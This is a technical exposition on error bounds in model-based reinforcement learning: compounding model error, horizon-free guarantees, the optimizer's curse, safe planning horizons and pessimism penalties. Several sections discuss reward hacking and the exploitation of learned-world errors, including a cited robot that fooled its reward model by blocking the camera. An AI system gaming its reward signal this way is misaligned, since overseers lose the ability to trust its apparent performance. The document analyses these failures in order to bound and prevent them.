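Much of deep reinforcement learning trains a network to output one predicted next state and penalizes the squared distance to the recorded one. A predicted frame that is slightly wrong in every pixel has a tiny loss but a total variation error of 1. Jiang cites Talvitie's finding that models of raw pixels easily produce impossible frames, whereas a model with small total variation error would produce real observations most of the time.

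Distance-based losses still work in some domains, which Jiang attributes to smoothness. Suppose V̂, the value function in the learned world, is L-Lipschitz. If the predicted next state is off by some distance, the value then changes by at most L times that distance, and this bound is enough for the exact formula for V̂ − V. Linear control problems satisfy the Lipschitz condition on any bounded region, because their value functions are quadratic.

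The constant L can itself grow with the horizon. If the policy and both learned models are Lipschitz, V̂ has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_r(1 + L_π)/(1 − γκ), the same fraction as in Timor and colleagues' bound. In the example above, this is 18 at κ = 0.9 and 200 at κ = 1. Fan and Ramadge note that L may also grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ) in an earlier bound that assumes a Lipschitz value function, so that bound may grow faster than linearly in the horizon, even though it looks linear. They also doubt that such a constant usually exists, since a small push to a robot's leg can decide whether the robot falls.

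### Losses that compare only rewards

Training the model on rewards alone can avoid the need to predict complicated observations. The procedure starts the learned dynamics from a recorded state, replays the recorded actions, and penalizes squared differences between predicted and recorded rewards. Jiang calls this the "MuZero loss" and gives two counterexamples, both with a known reward function.

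In one, the world is random. A robot opens a box, and a ball lies in the left or right half with equal probability. The robot then reaches left or right and earns 1 if it finds the ball. (Jiang's version has abstract states in place of the box.) A robot that looks first always earns 1. In a wrong model, the box always shows a blur, and reaching either way earns 0.5.

- Under the true model, the replay draws its own ball position, which agrees with the recorded one half the time. The expected squared error is 1/2.
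- Under the blur, the prediction is always 0.5 and the recorded reward is 0 or 1. The expected squared error is 1/4.

Training therefore favors the blurred model, even with unlimited data. That model assigns a value of 0.5 to the robot that looks, but the real value is 1. Talvitie's paired rollouts have the same problem when outcomes are random.

In the other counterexample, the world is deterministic and the horizon matters a great deal. An agent presses left or right T times, and only the last press affects the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. The wrong model's state records the whole sequence, and the model matches the real environment on every sequence except all rights, for which it gives a reward of 100. If the data come from random presses, a recorded attempt reveals the error with probability 2^(−T), or about one in a billion at T = 30. Yet the model assigns a value of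 100 to the policy that always presses right, whose real value is 0.

Likelihood training on single transitions would quickly rule out this model, because the model predicts the wrong next state after half of the presses. The 100 is also in a state that the real environment never produces. Jiang concedes that the definition of coverage could be at fault, since the data never visit most of the wrong model's states.

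### Guarantees without a horizon

Suppose a robot must hold a cup for T steps and earns a reward of 1 if it is still holding the cup at the end. The true probability of a slip is 1/T per step, so the robot succeeds about 37% of the time. An engineer records 100 attempts and estimates the slip rate by counting the slips.

At T = 100, the recordings contain about 6,300 steps with the cup in hand, and the typical error in the estimated slip rate is 0.00125. At T = 1,000, they contain about 63,000, and the typical error is 0.000126. The resulting error in the predicted success rate is about 0.046 in both cases. The task is ten times longer, but each recording also contains ten times as many examples of the same dynamics. If the error in the slip rate had stayed at 0.00125, the model for the long task could have predicted a success rate of 11%.

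This is the idea behind horizon-free reinforcement learning. The survey *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its usual setting: the dynamics are the same at every step, and the total reward in an episode is at most 1. Wang and colleagues prove such guarantees for general model classes, using likelihood training followed by cautious planning. For K recorded trajectories and M candidate models, the value lost relative to a comparison policy is, up to constants and the allowed failure probability, at most

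√(C × Var × log M / K) + C × log M / K.

C measures how well the data cover the comparison policy, and Var is the variance of that policy's total reward. The length of the task does not appear. (When the agent collects its own data, logarithms of the length remain.)

The proof that removes the dependence on the horizon in that online case measures transition errors by the squared Hellinger distance, ½ Σ(√P − √P̂)², where the sum is over next states.

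1. Likelihood training limits the squared Hellinger distances added up over every step of every recorded trajectory. Apart from logarithms, this total doesn't grow with T.
2. At each step, the proof compares the average next value under the true and the learned dynamics. The difference is at most of order √(Varₜ × Dₜ) + Dₜ, where Dₜ is the squared Hellinger distance at that step and Varₜ is the variance of the next value.
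3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √(Varₜ × Dₜ) over the steps is at most √(sum of Varₜ × sum of Dₜ).
4. The variances of the individual steps add up to roughly the variance of the total reward, which can't exceed 1/4 if the total lies between 0 and 1. A further argument handles the difference between learned and true values in these variances.

The usual argument bounds the error at each step by total variation, which ignores the variance of the next state's value and brings back a factor of the horizon. The refined argument uses the fact that when a task's total reward is at most 1, that variance can't be large at every step.

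Each assumption matters. If the dynamics changed from step to step, the model would need a separate transition function for each step, and log M would grow in proportion to T. C can also depend on the length of the task. For small finite problems, Wang and colleagues bound C by 2/ρ, where ρ is the smallest probability with which the data-collecting policy reaches any state and action at any given step. In a long task, ρ may be tiny, which makes this bound large. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) also assumes finite states and actions. Its algorithm updates the fitted model only at preset counts, such as each time a count doubles, so the number of models it can produce doesn't depend on the length of the episode.

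### If the reward is learned too

Both of these results assume the reward function is known. When the reward is learned, the difference between r̂ and r adds up along the trajectory, and bounding the total true reward does not bound this sum. A fixed error of ε_r per step contributes up to Tε_r to the error in value, however many trajectories the agent has recorded.

The argument could probably be extended to the case where the recordings include the true reward at every step. The reward can then be treated as part of the outcome that the model predicts, so one likelihood fit can cover both the dynamics and the reward. The proof would be much the same if every candidate model kept the total reward between 0 and 1 and one of them were exactly right. This extension would not cover a success detector trained on a separate set of images or a general-purpose model asked to judge a video. Their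 mistakes are systematic, and more trajectories don't reduce them.

Scoring the whole attempt once avoids summing reward errors over its steps. If that score is within ε of the true score on every attempt the learned world can generate, it adds at most ε to the error in the agent's value, however long the task is. This condition is hard to meet because some generated attempts have no true score.

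### When no candidate model is right

The horizon-free guarantees also assume that the model class contains the true dynamics, which is hard to believe of a neural network that simulates a kitchen or the internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies imitation learning and sequence models, such as language models trained to predict the next token, without this assumption. For one fixed agent, the results carry over to a simulated text world if the simulator's output takes the place of the imitator's actions and the agent's commands are treated as part of the environment.

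If the model class contains the true distribution, errors don't compound in next-token prediction trained with the usual logarithmic loss. The Hellinger distance between the distributions of whole generated and real sequences shrinks with the number of training sequences and doesn't depend on their length, as long as the class doesn't grow with length. That distance limits the error in the average of any score between 0 and 1.

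If the model class does not contain the true dynamics, the error can again grow with the length of the task. Rohatgi and colleagues give cases in which the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the truth, but the model that training selects has one of order ε²T, up to the maximum. For example, suppose one simulator of a computer terminal is exact in 999 sessions out of 1,000 and badly wrong at every step of the remaining session, while another has a small chance of error at every step of every session. Logarithmic loss adds up over steps, so the first simulator accumulates a large loss in its one bad session, and the second can have the lower total loss. But when sessions are long, the second makes errors in most of them.

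Rohatgi and colleagues show that cross-validation and smoothing reduce the factor to roughly T, and that no method built from separate per-step losses can guarantee a smaller one. The lower bound is limited because its construction uses a separate set of models for each step and the best model's error is only 2^(−T). The ρ-estimator avoids the factor by comparing candidates on the probabilities of whole sequences and capping each sequence's influence, but it requires a search over pairs of candidates that is impractical for large models.

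These factors apply to the squared distance, so the error in the average score grows as √T × ε. This growth is measured relative to the best model in the class, whose own error over a whole sequence may also rise with length.

Li and Yang (2024), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, find a similar remaining loss for agents that learn a transition model while acting. Let ζ be the error that remains in the predicted average value of the next state, averaged over the states that a policy reaches. With rewards up to 1 per step, their regret bound contains a term proportional to ζ times the episode length T times the number of episodes. This allows a loss of order Tζ per episode, which further practice doesn't remove. Next-state values can be as large as T, so a total variation error of δ can produce a ζ of up to δT and a loss of order δT². The quadratic bound is therefore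 the relevant one for errors that more data can't fix.

### Short rollouts from real states

If error grows with rollout length, an obvious remedy is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) popularized this with branched rollouts, which start from states recorded in the real environment and run the learned dynamics for only k steps. The recorded states came from earlier policies, so the method replaces some model error with error from the mismatch between those policies and the current one.

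Let ε_m be the transition error on the recorded data, and ε_π the largest total variation between the two policies' choices of action. For rewards up to 1, Fan and Ramadge restate the original bound in a form that simplifies to

V ≥ V_branch − 2H(γ^k H ε_π + k ε_m),

where V_branch is the value that the branched rollouts suggest. The model error now carries a factor of kH, where a full rollout has γH². At H = 100 and k = 5, that is 500 against 9,900.

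Each extra step in the model adds 2Hε_m to the penalty and removes 2Hγ^k ε_π, so it reduces the penalty only while ε_m < γ^k ε_π. If the policy mismatch ε_π is ten times the model error ε_m, the best length at γ = 0.99 is about 229 steps. If the model error is larger than the policy mismatch, the penalty is smallest when the model isn't used at all.

The bound favours long rollouts only when the model is so accurate that following the new policy for longer is worth the extra error. Its model-error term still rises with the rollout length k, which answers Fan and Ramadge's objection that a bound favouring long rollouts contradicts the known accumulation of error. Their stronger objection is that the bound uses total variation, which is a poor measure of error in the deterministic simulators used for the experiments the bound was meant to explain.

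Their own analysis ends each rollout at random, with a continuation probability β below γ. This lowers the coefficient of the model error from γ/(1−γ)² to β/((1−β)(1−γ)), or from 9,900 to 900 at γ = 0.99 and β = 0.9. The coefficient of the policy mismatch is still of order H². Restarting from the middle of real rollouts also changes the mix of states, which adds a term of β/(γ − β), or 10 points out of 100 at these settings, even when the model is exact and the policy is unchanged.

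All of these terms shrink or stay the same as β falls to zero, so minimising the bound alone would lead to rollouts of zero length. An agent trained that way maximises only its immediate reward. In Fan and Ramadge's example, a simulated robot's reward is its velocity minus a penalty for effort, so its best action would be to do nothing. They estimate that β of about 0.9 is enough for such tasks, since the original experiments used rollouts of 2 steps early on and sometimes lengthened them to 16 or 26.

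Branching also protects the reward model. In the earlier example of video that drifts into unrealistic frames, 39% of 50-step rollouts drift, but only 5% of 5-step rollouts would. Most of the frames the detector receives would then resemble its training data.

A short rollout leaves out later rewards, so most systems add an estimate of the value beyond its last step, as Dreamer 4 does with its value head. This estimate can bring back the long-horizon error. In the earlier example, the cup slips only in simulation, with probability 0.01 per step, and γ = 0.99. If the value head trains only on imagined transitions and assigns zero value to a dropped cup, its value for a held cup must satisfy v = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × v. The solution is 50.25, the same as for an endless rollout in the learned world, even if every rollout lasts one step. Short rollouts remove the long-horizon error from the value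 only if the estimate at their end learns from real transitions.

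## What changes when a policy is optimized against the learned world?

The learned value V̂ of a policy fixed in advance may be too high or too low. Training searches many policies for the one with the highest V̂, so it tends to favor policies whose value is overestimated.

### Regret is at most twice the value error

Let π* be the policy with the highest real value and π̂ the policy that training returns, which has the highest value in the learned world. Regret is the real value lost by deploying π̂ instead of π*. Adding and subtracting the two learned values gives

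V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket can't be positive because π̂ has the highest V̂, so if no policy's value is wrong by more than B, regret is at most 2B. Lobel and Parr derive the bound this way, and *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) proves it as a lemma. If training stops early and some other policy would score η higher in the learned world, the bound becomes 2B + η.

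With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_r = 0.05, the tight bound gives B = 52.3, so 2B is more than 100, the most any policy can earn. A policy can in fact lose all 100 points. Suppose the robot can either hold the cup or wave at a second cup on a high shelf. Holding is worth 100 in reality but only 47.7 in the learned world, where the cup sometimes slips and the detector gives too little reward. Waving earns nothing in reality. In the learned world, the detector gives it a reward of 0.05 per step, and at each step there is a 1% chance that the second cup drops into a rack, where it earns 1 per step forever. Waving then has a learned value of 52.3, so the policy optimized in the learned world waves, and its regret is 100.

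The two errors behind the factor of 2 behave differently. If we keep their signs, regret is at most the amount by which the learned world underestimates the value of π* plus the amount by which it overestimates the value of π̂. The best policy, π*, doesn't depend on the model's errors, so nothing makes its underestimate especially large. But training selects π̂ for a high V̂, which is the real value plus the overestimate, so it favors policies with large overestimates. Ariq and Ahmad state the same bound as the error in the difference between the two policies' values.

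The overestimate is positive on average even if each policy's learned value is right on average. Because π̂ maximizes V̂, the average of V̂(π̂) is at least the average of V̂(π*). That second average equals V(π*), and no policy is truly worth more. Smith and Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. In their example, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, an analyst estimates the values of three options that are all truly worth 0. The estimates are independent, with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest estimate is 0.85 on average.

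### Selection lines up independent errors

Suppose training chooses among 1,000 policies that are equally good in reality. The reward error and the dynamics error each shift a policy's learned value by a random amount, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shifts are independent from one policy to the next.

If 1,000 policies have the same true value, and the learned dynamics and learned rewards each add an independent standard normal error to a policy's estimated value, the total error has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the policy with the highest estimate is overrated by 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6, on average, with 2.3 coming from each error. Only a quarter of the policies have two positive errors, but the winner almost always does. A policy with a reward error of +3 and a dynamics error of −1 loses to one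 with +2.3 on both.

If the two errors have correlation ρ, the average overestimate of the winner's value is 3.24 × √(2 + 2ρ). This is 6.5 when the errors are perfectly correlated and 0 when they are perfectly opposed. The table shows how the overestimate grows with the number of candidates.

| Number of policies | Perfectly opposed | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
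| 100 | 0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 6.9 | 9.7 |

When the two errors differ in size, most of the selected policy's overestimated value comes from the larger one. If the dynamics error has a standard deviation of 3 and the reward error has one of 1, the selected policy's value in the learned world is 10.2 too high, and 9.2 of that comes from the dynamics error.

The growth in the table is slow because large errors are very rare under a normal distribution. A success detector may instead be right about nearly every policy and very wrong about a few. Suppose it overrates one policy in 1,000 by 50 points and scores the others correctly. A search over 10 policies has a 1% chance of including an overrated one, while a search over 1,000 has a 63% chance.

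These examples involve no regret because all the policies are equally good. Suppose instead that their real values vary with a standard deviation of 1. With independent errors, the winner's learned value is about 5.6 above the average policy's, and a third of that advantage, 1.9, is real. The best available policy has a real value 3.2 above average, so the regret is about 1.4. With perfectly correlated errors, the regret is 1.8.

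The overestimate in the independent case falls from 4.6 to 3.7 when the real values differ, because the choice then depends on those values as well as on the errors. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report the same tendency in their simulations, where expected disappointment shrinks as the options' real values differ more.

Real training compares related policies rather than 1,000 unrelated ones. Similar policies visit similar states and share many errors, which reduces the effective number of candidates, but a gradient can also follow a growing error from one policy to the next. Ariq and Ahmad tested simple selection by drawing pools of 8, 16 or 32 finished policies and choosing the policy with the highest learned value from each pool. On walker-walk, normalized regret rose from 0.047 with 8 candidates to 0.083 with 32, as the optimizer's curse predicts.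 On cheetah-run, where the model ranked policies more accurately, regret fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001. The pools overlapped and all came from the same 45 policies, so the experiment amounts to one case of regret rising with pool size and one of it falling.

### Why the two errors often agree

In many systems, including Dreamer 4, the reward model and the dynamics model share a latent state. If that state leaves out whether a cup is cracked, the dynamics model can't predict a leak and the reward model can't penalize one. Both errors then inflate the estimated value of policies that grip too hard.

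Shared training data can have a similar effect. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, a state and action missing from the data get a reward of 0.5 and an equal chance of every next state. If the untried action really earns nothing and leads to a dead end, both guesses flatter it. If it is really the best action, both undersell it. The errors are therefore positively correlated in tasks where good rewards and good next states go together. (Jiang and colleagues drew the rewards and transitions of their test problems independently, so this effect would be absent there.)

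Human judgement can also carry errors from the learned dynamics into the learned reward. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze in which one simulated agent reaches the goal in 3 steps by passing through a wall, while another takes 7 steps by the legal route. A person asked which attempt is better at the task may choose the shortcut, and a reward model trained on that answer will reward the dynamics error. The paper proposes asking which attempt is more physically realistic and using the answers to correct the dynamics. With a program in place of the human judge, its basic method needed about a million comparisons to reach an error similar to that from 1,000 recorded transitions.

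Reward and dynamics errors can also be correlated because the reward was inferred from an expert's behaviour using the wrong dynamics. Suppose an expert always holds cups gently because a firm grip scuffs them, and a gentle grip never slips in reality. If the learned dynamics predict that it often slips, the expert will seem to accept dropped cups, and the inferred reward may rate them nearly as highly as held ones. This reward error offsets the dynamics error for the expert's own policy, but it also gives a high score to a policy that throws the cup on the floor.

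*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) points out that errors in the estimated transitions can make the inferred reward wrong, and proposes learning the two together. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) studies people who misunderstand how a system responds to them. Standard methods infer the wrong rewards from these people's behaviour, but inferring their beliefs about the dynamics first gives accurate rewards.

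*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. It proves that, for almost any sensible assumption about how experts choose actions, no guarantee better than 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true rewards is possible once the assumed dynamics differ from the real ones, however slightly. This is a worst case over all possible reward functions. Skalse and Abate note that prior knowledge about the reward might rule out the bad cases, as long as it doesn't also rule out the true reward.

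Value-equivalent models such as MuZero's can have opposed errors instead, but mainly near the policies that produced the data.

### A low average reward error can hide a high regret

A reward model can be accurate on average and still lead training to a useless policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of a robot that tricked its reward model by positioning itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Suppose one recorded frame in 1,000 shows the gripper blocking the camera, and the reward model scores these frames 1 when the true reward is 0. If it is right on every other frame, its average error on the data is 0.001. At γ = 0.99, a policy that keeps the gripper in front of the camera has a learned value of about 100 and a real value of 0.

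Even with perfect dynamics, the average error in this example understates the trained policy's reward error, because the misjudged state makes up only 0.1% of the data and the policy stays there all the time. In general, if a policy visits every state and action at most C times as often as the data do, its average reward error is at most C times the average error on the data. Here C is 1,000. Wrong dynamics can make the error worse by taking the policy to states that the data don't contain, where no finite C applies.

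Limiting the largest reward error to ε_r gives better protection, since regret with exact dynamics is then at most 2Hε_r. It still doesn't guarantee that policies are ranked correctly. Skalse and Abate point out that a tiny reward and its negative are very close but rank policies in opposite order.

### Reward hacking and model exploitation as inversions

Two papers study when a learned world ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues keep the dynamics exact and call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

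In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms. If each room is really worth 1 and the learned reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the true and learned rewards are an unhackable pair, because the learned reward never ranks a worse choice strictly higher. If it counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the learned reward ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. Ignoring differences in the rooms' values can also make a pair hackable. A learned reward of 1 for every room is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It is hackable if the last room is worth 3, because cleaning that room alone is then better than cleaning the other two, which the learned reward ranks higher.

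The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues concerns policies that can choose actions at random. Suppose the set of allowed policies contains an open subset, meaning that for some policy, every small enough change in its action probabilities gives another allowed policy. Then two rewards are hackable unless they rank all the allowed policies the same way or one reward gives all of those policies the same value.

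The proof relies on value being a weighted sum of rewards, V = H × Σ d(s, a) r(s, a). Each policy can be drawn as a point whose coordinates are its occupancies d(s, a), and each reward function as a direction in the same space. A policy's value increases as its point moves along the reward's direction. If the true and learned rewards have different directions, some small move raises value under one and lowers it under the other. An open set contains both ends of such a move, so it contains an inversion, a pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

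The theorem still applies when the search is limited to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best learned value, or to the set of all policies that take one action in each state with a probability of, say, at least 99%.

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, give the matching definition for dynamics. Two transition models are exploitable if, under the same reward, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The proof for rewards doesn't carry over, because value is linear in the reward but not in the dynamics. Doubling every reward doubles the value, but averaging two transition models doesn't average their values. At γ = 0.99, the value of a held cup is 100 if it never slips and 33.6 if it slips with probability 0.02 per step. These values average 66.8, but the value at the average slip probability, 0.01, is 50.3.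 Transition probabilities also can't be negative, so dynamics can't be reversed by changing their sign, as rewards can.

Their proof works with how value changes as the policy changes.

1. In a finite problem, the value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so it varies smoothly.
2. At any policy that gives every action some probability, compare the direction in which the real value rises fastest with the direction in which the learned value rises fastest.
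3. If the two directions differ, some small change in the policy raises one value and lowers the other. A step along that change and a step against it give two policies in an inversion.
4. If the directions agree everywhere in the open subset, the smoothness of the functions extends the agreement to all policies. The learned value is then an increasing function of the real one, so the rankings are identical.

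The theorem is therefore the same as for rewards. On any policy set that contains an open subset, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof is about value functions and doesn't require both worlds to have the same reward, so it also covers a learned world with errors in both dynamics and rewards. It includes the theorem of Skalse and colleagues as a special case.

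Other results about reward hacking do fail for dynamics. For a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward has a non-constant unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently by giving equal value to some that the original reward ranks as unequal. Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a missing condition, that the policies' occupancies must not all lie on one line, which rules out sets of only two policies.

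There is no such guarantee for dynamics. In one problem with two states, the agent has three policies. The first earns a reward of 1 in both states, the second earns 1 in only one state, and the third earns nothing in either. The policies rank in that order under every possible transition model. The guarantee fails because no other ranking is possible, which also means that no dynamics error could mislead the agent. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open which finite problems do have such a guarantee.

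A wrong reward can cause any reversal in the ranking of policies that wrong dynamics can, as well as some that they can't. For example, if the reward depends only on the action and each policy always repeats a single action of its own, the dynamics don't affect the values, while a wrong reward can still reverse the ranking.

### How much harm an inversion implies

The theorems prove that an inversion exists, but not how large it is or whether training will reach it. A learned world that is wrong by one part in a million almost certainly contains inversions, though the value lost to them may be too small to notice. Even a large inversion does no harm if it involves two poor policies and training ends at the best policy. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

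They also note that their definition treats the two directions alike, although they carry different risks. A complicated policy with a very high real value but a low learned value is unlikely to appear during training, so missing it matters little. A simple policy with the same mismatch is more worrying because it may appear early, while the learned reward still looks trustworthy, and the real value then falls as training continues.

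Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that requiring a learned reward to be unhackable is too restrictive. They argue that a policy should count as reward hacking only if its true reward falls below a threshold. They also exclude cases where the learned reward was never a reasonable stand-in for the true one.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and others, who built imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some experiments, the true reward rose with the learned one at first and then collapsed while the learned one kept rising, so a check early in training would have missed the problem.

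### The safe horizon

To separate large inversions from trivial ones, Bhamidipaty and colleagues introduce a tolerance, ε. Two transition models are ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, each model prefers a different one by more than ε. With exact rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that this is impossible for any set of policies if the effective horizon is at most

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

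For δ = 0.01 and a tolerated inversion of 1, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11, which corresponds to γ ≈ 0.909. A simpler rule, H < √(ε/δ), gives a limit of 10.

If π is better than π′ by more than ε in the real world, but π′ is better than π by more than ε in the learned world, adding the two differences shows that the value errors of π and π′ sum to more than 2ε, so at least one error is larger than ε. This can't happen if the tight bound on value error is at most ε, and solving for the horizon where the bound equals ε gives the formula. The limit can't be improved, because the size of the inversion equals the tight bound in a problem where the learned world swaps an action that keeps the reward with one that loses it with probability δ.

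Regret can exceed 1 at a horizon of 11, because the worse policy may have only a slightly higher value in the learned world. Suppose holding the cup is worth 11 in reality and 10 in the learned world. The robot could instead balance the cup on a tray for 0.91 per step. In reality, the tray has a 1% chance per step of dropping the cup for good. In the learned world, it has a 1% chance per step of sliding the cup into the rack, where it earns 1 per step. The tray is therefore worth 9.1 in reality and 10.1 in the learned world. Training chooses the tray because its learned value is 0.1 higher, which loses 1.9 in real value. The regret bound caps the loss at 2ε, which is 2 here.

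### The safe horizon when the reward is also wrong

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove the theorem only for exact rewards. The extension below is not in their paper, but it follows from their proof if we put the reward error back into the tight bound.

With γ = 1 − 1/H, the tight bound becomes

B = H × [δ(H − 1) + ε_r] / [1 + δ(H − 1)].

The rest of the proof is unchanged, so inversions larger than ε are impossible when B ≤ ε. Multiplying out gives

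δH² + (ε_r − δ − εδ)H ≤ ε(1 − δ).

For δ = 0.01, ε = 1 and ε_r = 0.05, this condition is 0.01H² + 0.03H ≤ 0.99, so the safe horizon falls from 11 to about 8.6. As with the tight bound, the rewards in both worlds must lie between 0 and 1. The next table gives the safe horizon for other errors, with the tolerated inversion still at 1.

| Transition error δ | Exact reward | ε_r = 0.01 | ε_r = 0.05 |
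|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 27.9 | 15.7 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 62.4 | 19.3 |

The reward error matters more as the dynamics improve. Even with perfect dynamics, the condition is Hε_r ≤ ε, so a reward error of 0.05 limits the horizon to 20 when ε = 1.

The extended limit is also exact. Suppose that in reality a gentle grip earns 1 per step and never slips, while a firm grip earns 0.95 and slips 1% of the time, and that the learned world swaps the two. At H = 11, the gentle grip is really worth 11 and the firm grip 9.5, while the learned values are reversed. This inversion of 1.5 is larger than the limit of 1 that would apply if the learned rewards were exact.

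A fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because the largest possible value is H. An inversion of 1 is 9% of the maximum at H = 11 but only 0.3% at Dreamer 4's horizon of about 333. If the tolerance is instead a fraction f of the maximum, the condition becomes

δ(H − 1) ≤ (f − ε_r)/(1 − f).

With f = 10% and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 12.1 for exact rewards and 6.6 for a reward error of 0.05. When rewards are exact, cutting the transition error by a factor of 100 now lengthens the safe horizon almost 100-fold, compared with about 9-fold in the table. If the reward error is larger than f, no horizon is safe.

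### Planning with a shorter horizon

The safe horizon assumes that the real task has the same discount as the training. An engineer can also train with a shorter horizon than the task requires, accepting some short-sightedness in return for less exposure to model errors. Jiang and colleagues analysed this trade for models fitted to data. Let the task have horizon H_task and let the agent plan with a shorter horizon H. For known rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on regret is

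(H_task − H) + 2H²x,

where x is a statistical error that shrinks as 1/√n with n samples of each state and action. The first term is the cost of ignoring distant rewards, and the second is the cost of planning with a wrong model.

If x were fixed at 0.01, the bound for a task with a horizon of 100 would be 200 with full-length planning and would fall to its minimum of 87.5 at H = 25. This is still a weak guarantee, but it shows why an intermediate planning horizon can be best.

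In their theorem, x also grows slowly with the number of policies that could be optimal under the known reward for some choice of dynamics. At a discount of 0 there is typically only one such policy, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. The number never falls as the discount rises, and with 10 states and 2 actions it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies. A shorter horizon therefore works like a simpler model class in ordinary machine learning, because fewer policies are available to fit the errors in the data.

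This argument depends on knowing the reward. If the reward can vary as well, any policy could be optimal at any discount, so shortening the horizon no longer rules out any policies. When both the dynamics and the reward are learned from data, Jiang and colleagues prove a second bound using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise. In their simulations this complexity rose with the discount, but they didn't prove that it always does.

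One study tested planning with a lower discount than the task's on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, estimating both rewards and transitions from 5 to 50 short trajectories. The task discount was 0.99, but the planning discount with the lowest regret averaged about 0.4 to 0.65, rising with the amount of data. Cross-validation, which tests each candidate discount on data held out from the model, performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount at every amount of data.

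These problems probably favour short planning horizons. Each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so a choice has little effect many steps later. In a task like collecting Minecraft diamonds, where early steps matter only for what they make possible much later, a discount of 0.65 would give the agent almost no reason to begin.

One refinement is to vary the planning horizon by state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) estimates how much model error accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where the model is more accurate. It reports more efficient learning than its model-based and model-free baselines.

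Shortening the planning horizon helps much less with reward errors, because their share of the largest possible value doesn't depend on the horizon. The robot that blocks its own camera gets the full detector score at every step, so once the gripper is in place, blocking the camera looks like the best policy at any discount.

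## Can a penalty for uncertainty protect against both errors?

Training in a learned world favours policies whose value that world overestimates. A common defence is pessimism, which lowers the reward wherever the data give little support for the models' predictions. Most of the theory comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with online exploration, where algorithms raise the value of uncertain actions so that the agent tries them and gathers data. An offline agent can't gather more data, so if it overestimates an action, the mistake goes uncorrected. The survey's offline update adds the estimated reward to the estimated value of the next state and subtracts a single penalty. How large does that penalty have to be when both estimates are wrong?

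### What the penalty must contain

The mirror identity gives the answer, because it averages errors over the states that a policy visits in the learned world, where training takes place:

V̂ − V = H × E_d̂[(r̂ − r) + γ(P̂ − P)V].

Let ε_r(s, a) and δ(s, a) be the reward error and the transition error at one state and action. Real values lie between 0 and H, so the bracket is at most

u(s, a) = ε_r(s, a) + γHδ(s, a)

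in size. Now train on r̂ − u in place of r̂, and call the resulting value Ṽ.

1. For every policy, V is at least V̂ − H × E_d̂[u], which is Ṽ. The penalized value is therefore a lower bound on the real one.
2. The identity limits underestimates in the same way, so Ṽ is at least V − 2H × E_d̂[u].
3. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest Ṽ, and let π be any other policy. Then V(π̂) ≥ Ṽ(π̂) ≥ Ṽ(π) ≥ V(π) − 2H × E_d̂[u], where d̂ is now the occupancy of π.

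The regret against a good policy is therefore at most 2H times the average penalty along that policy's path. Errors elsewhere in the learned world don't affect this bound, however large they are, because the penalty removes any benefit from going where they occur.

The penalty can't make up for poor data about the good policy. For example, the robot can hold a cup or wave at a second cup on a shelf, and both actions have a reward error of 0.05 and a dynamics error of 0.01. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.05 + 0.99 = 1.04 per step. If the learned model is right about cups already on the floor or in the rack, the penalized value is −4.5 for holding and 0 for waving. Both values are valid lower bounds, but the robot still waves and loses 100 points.

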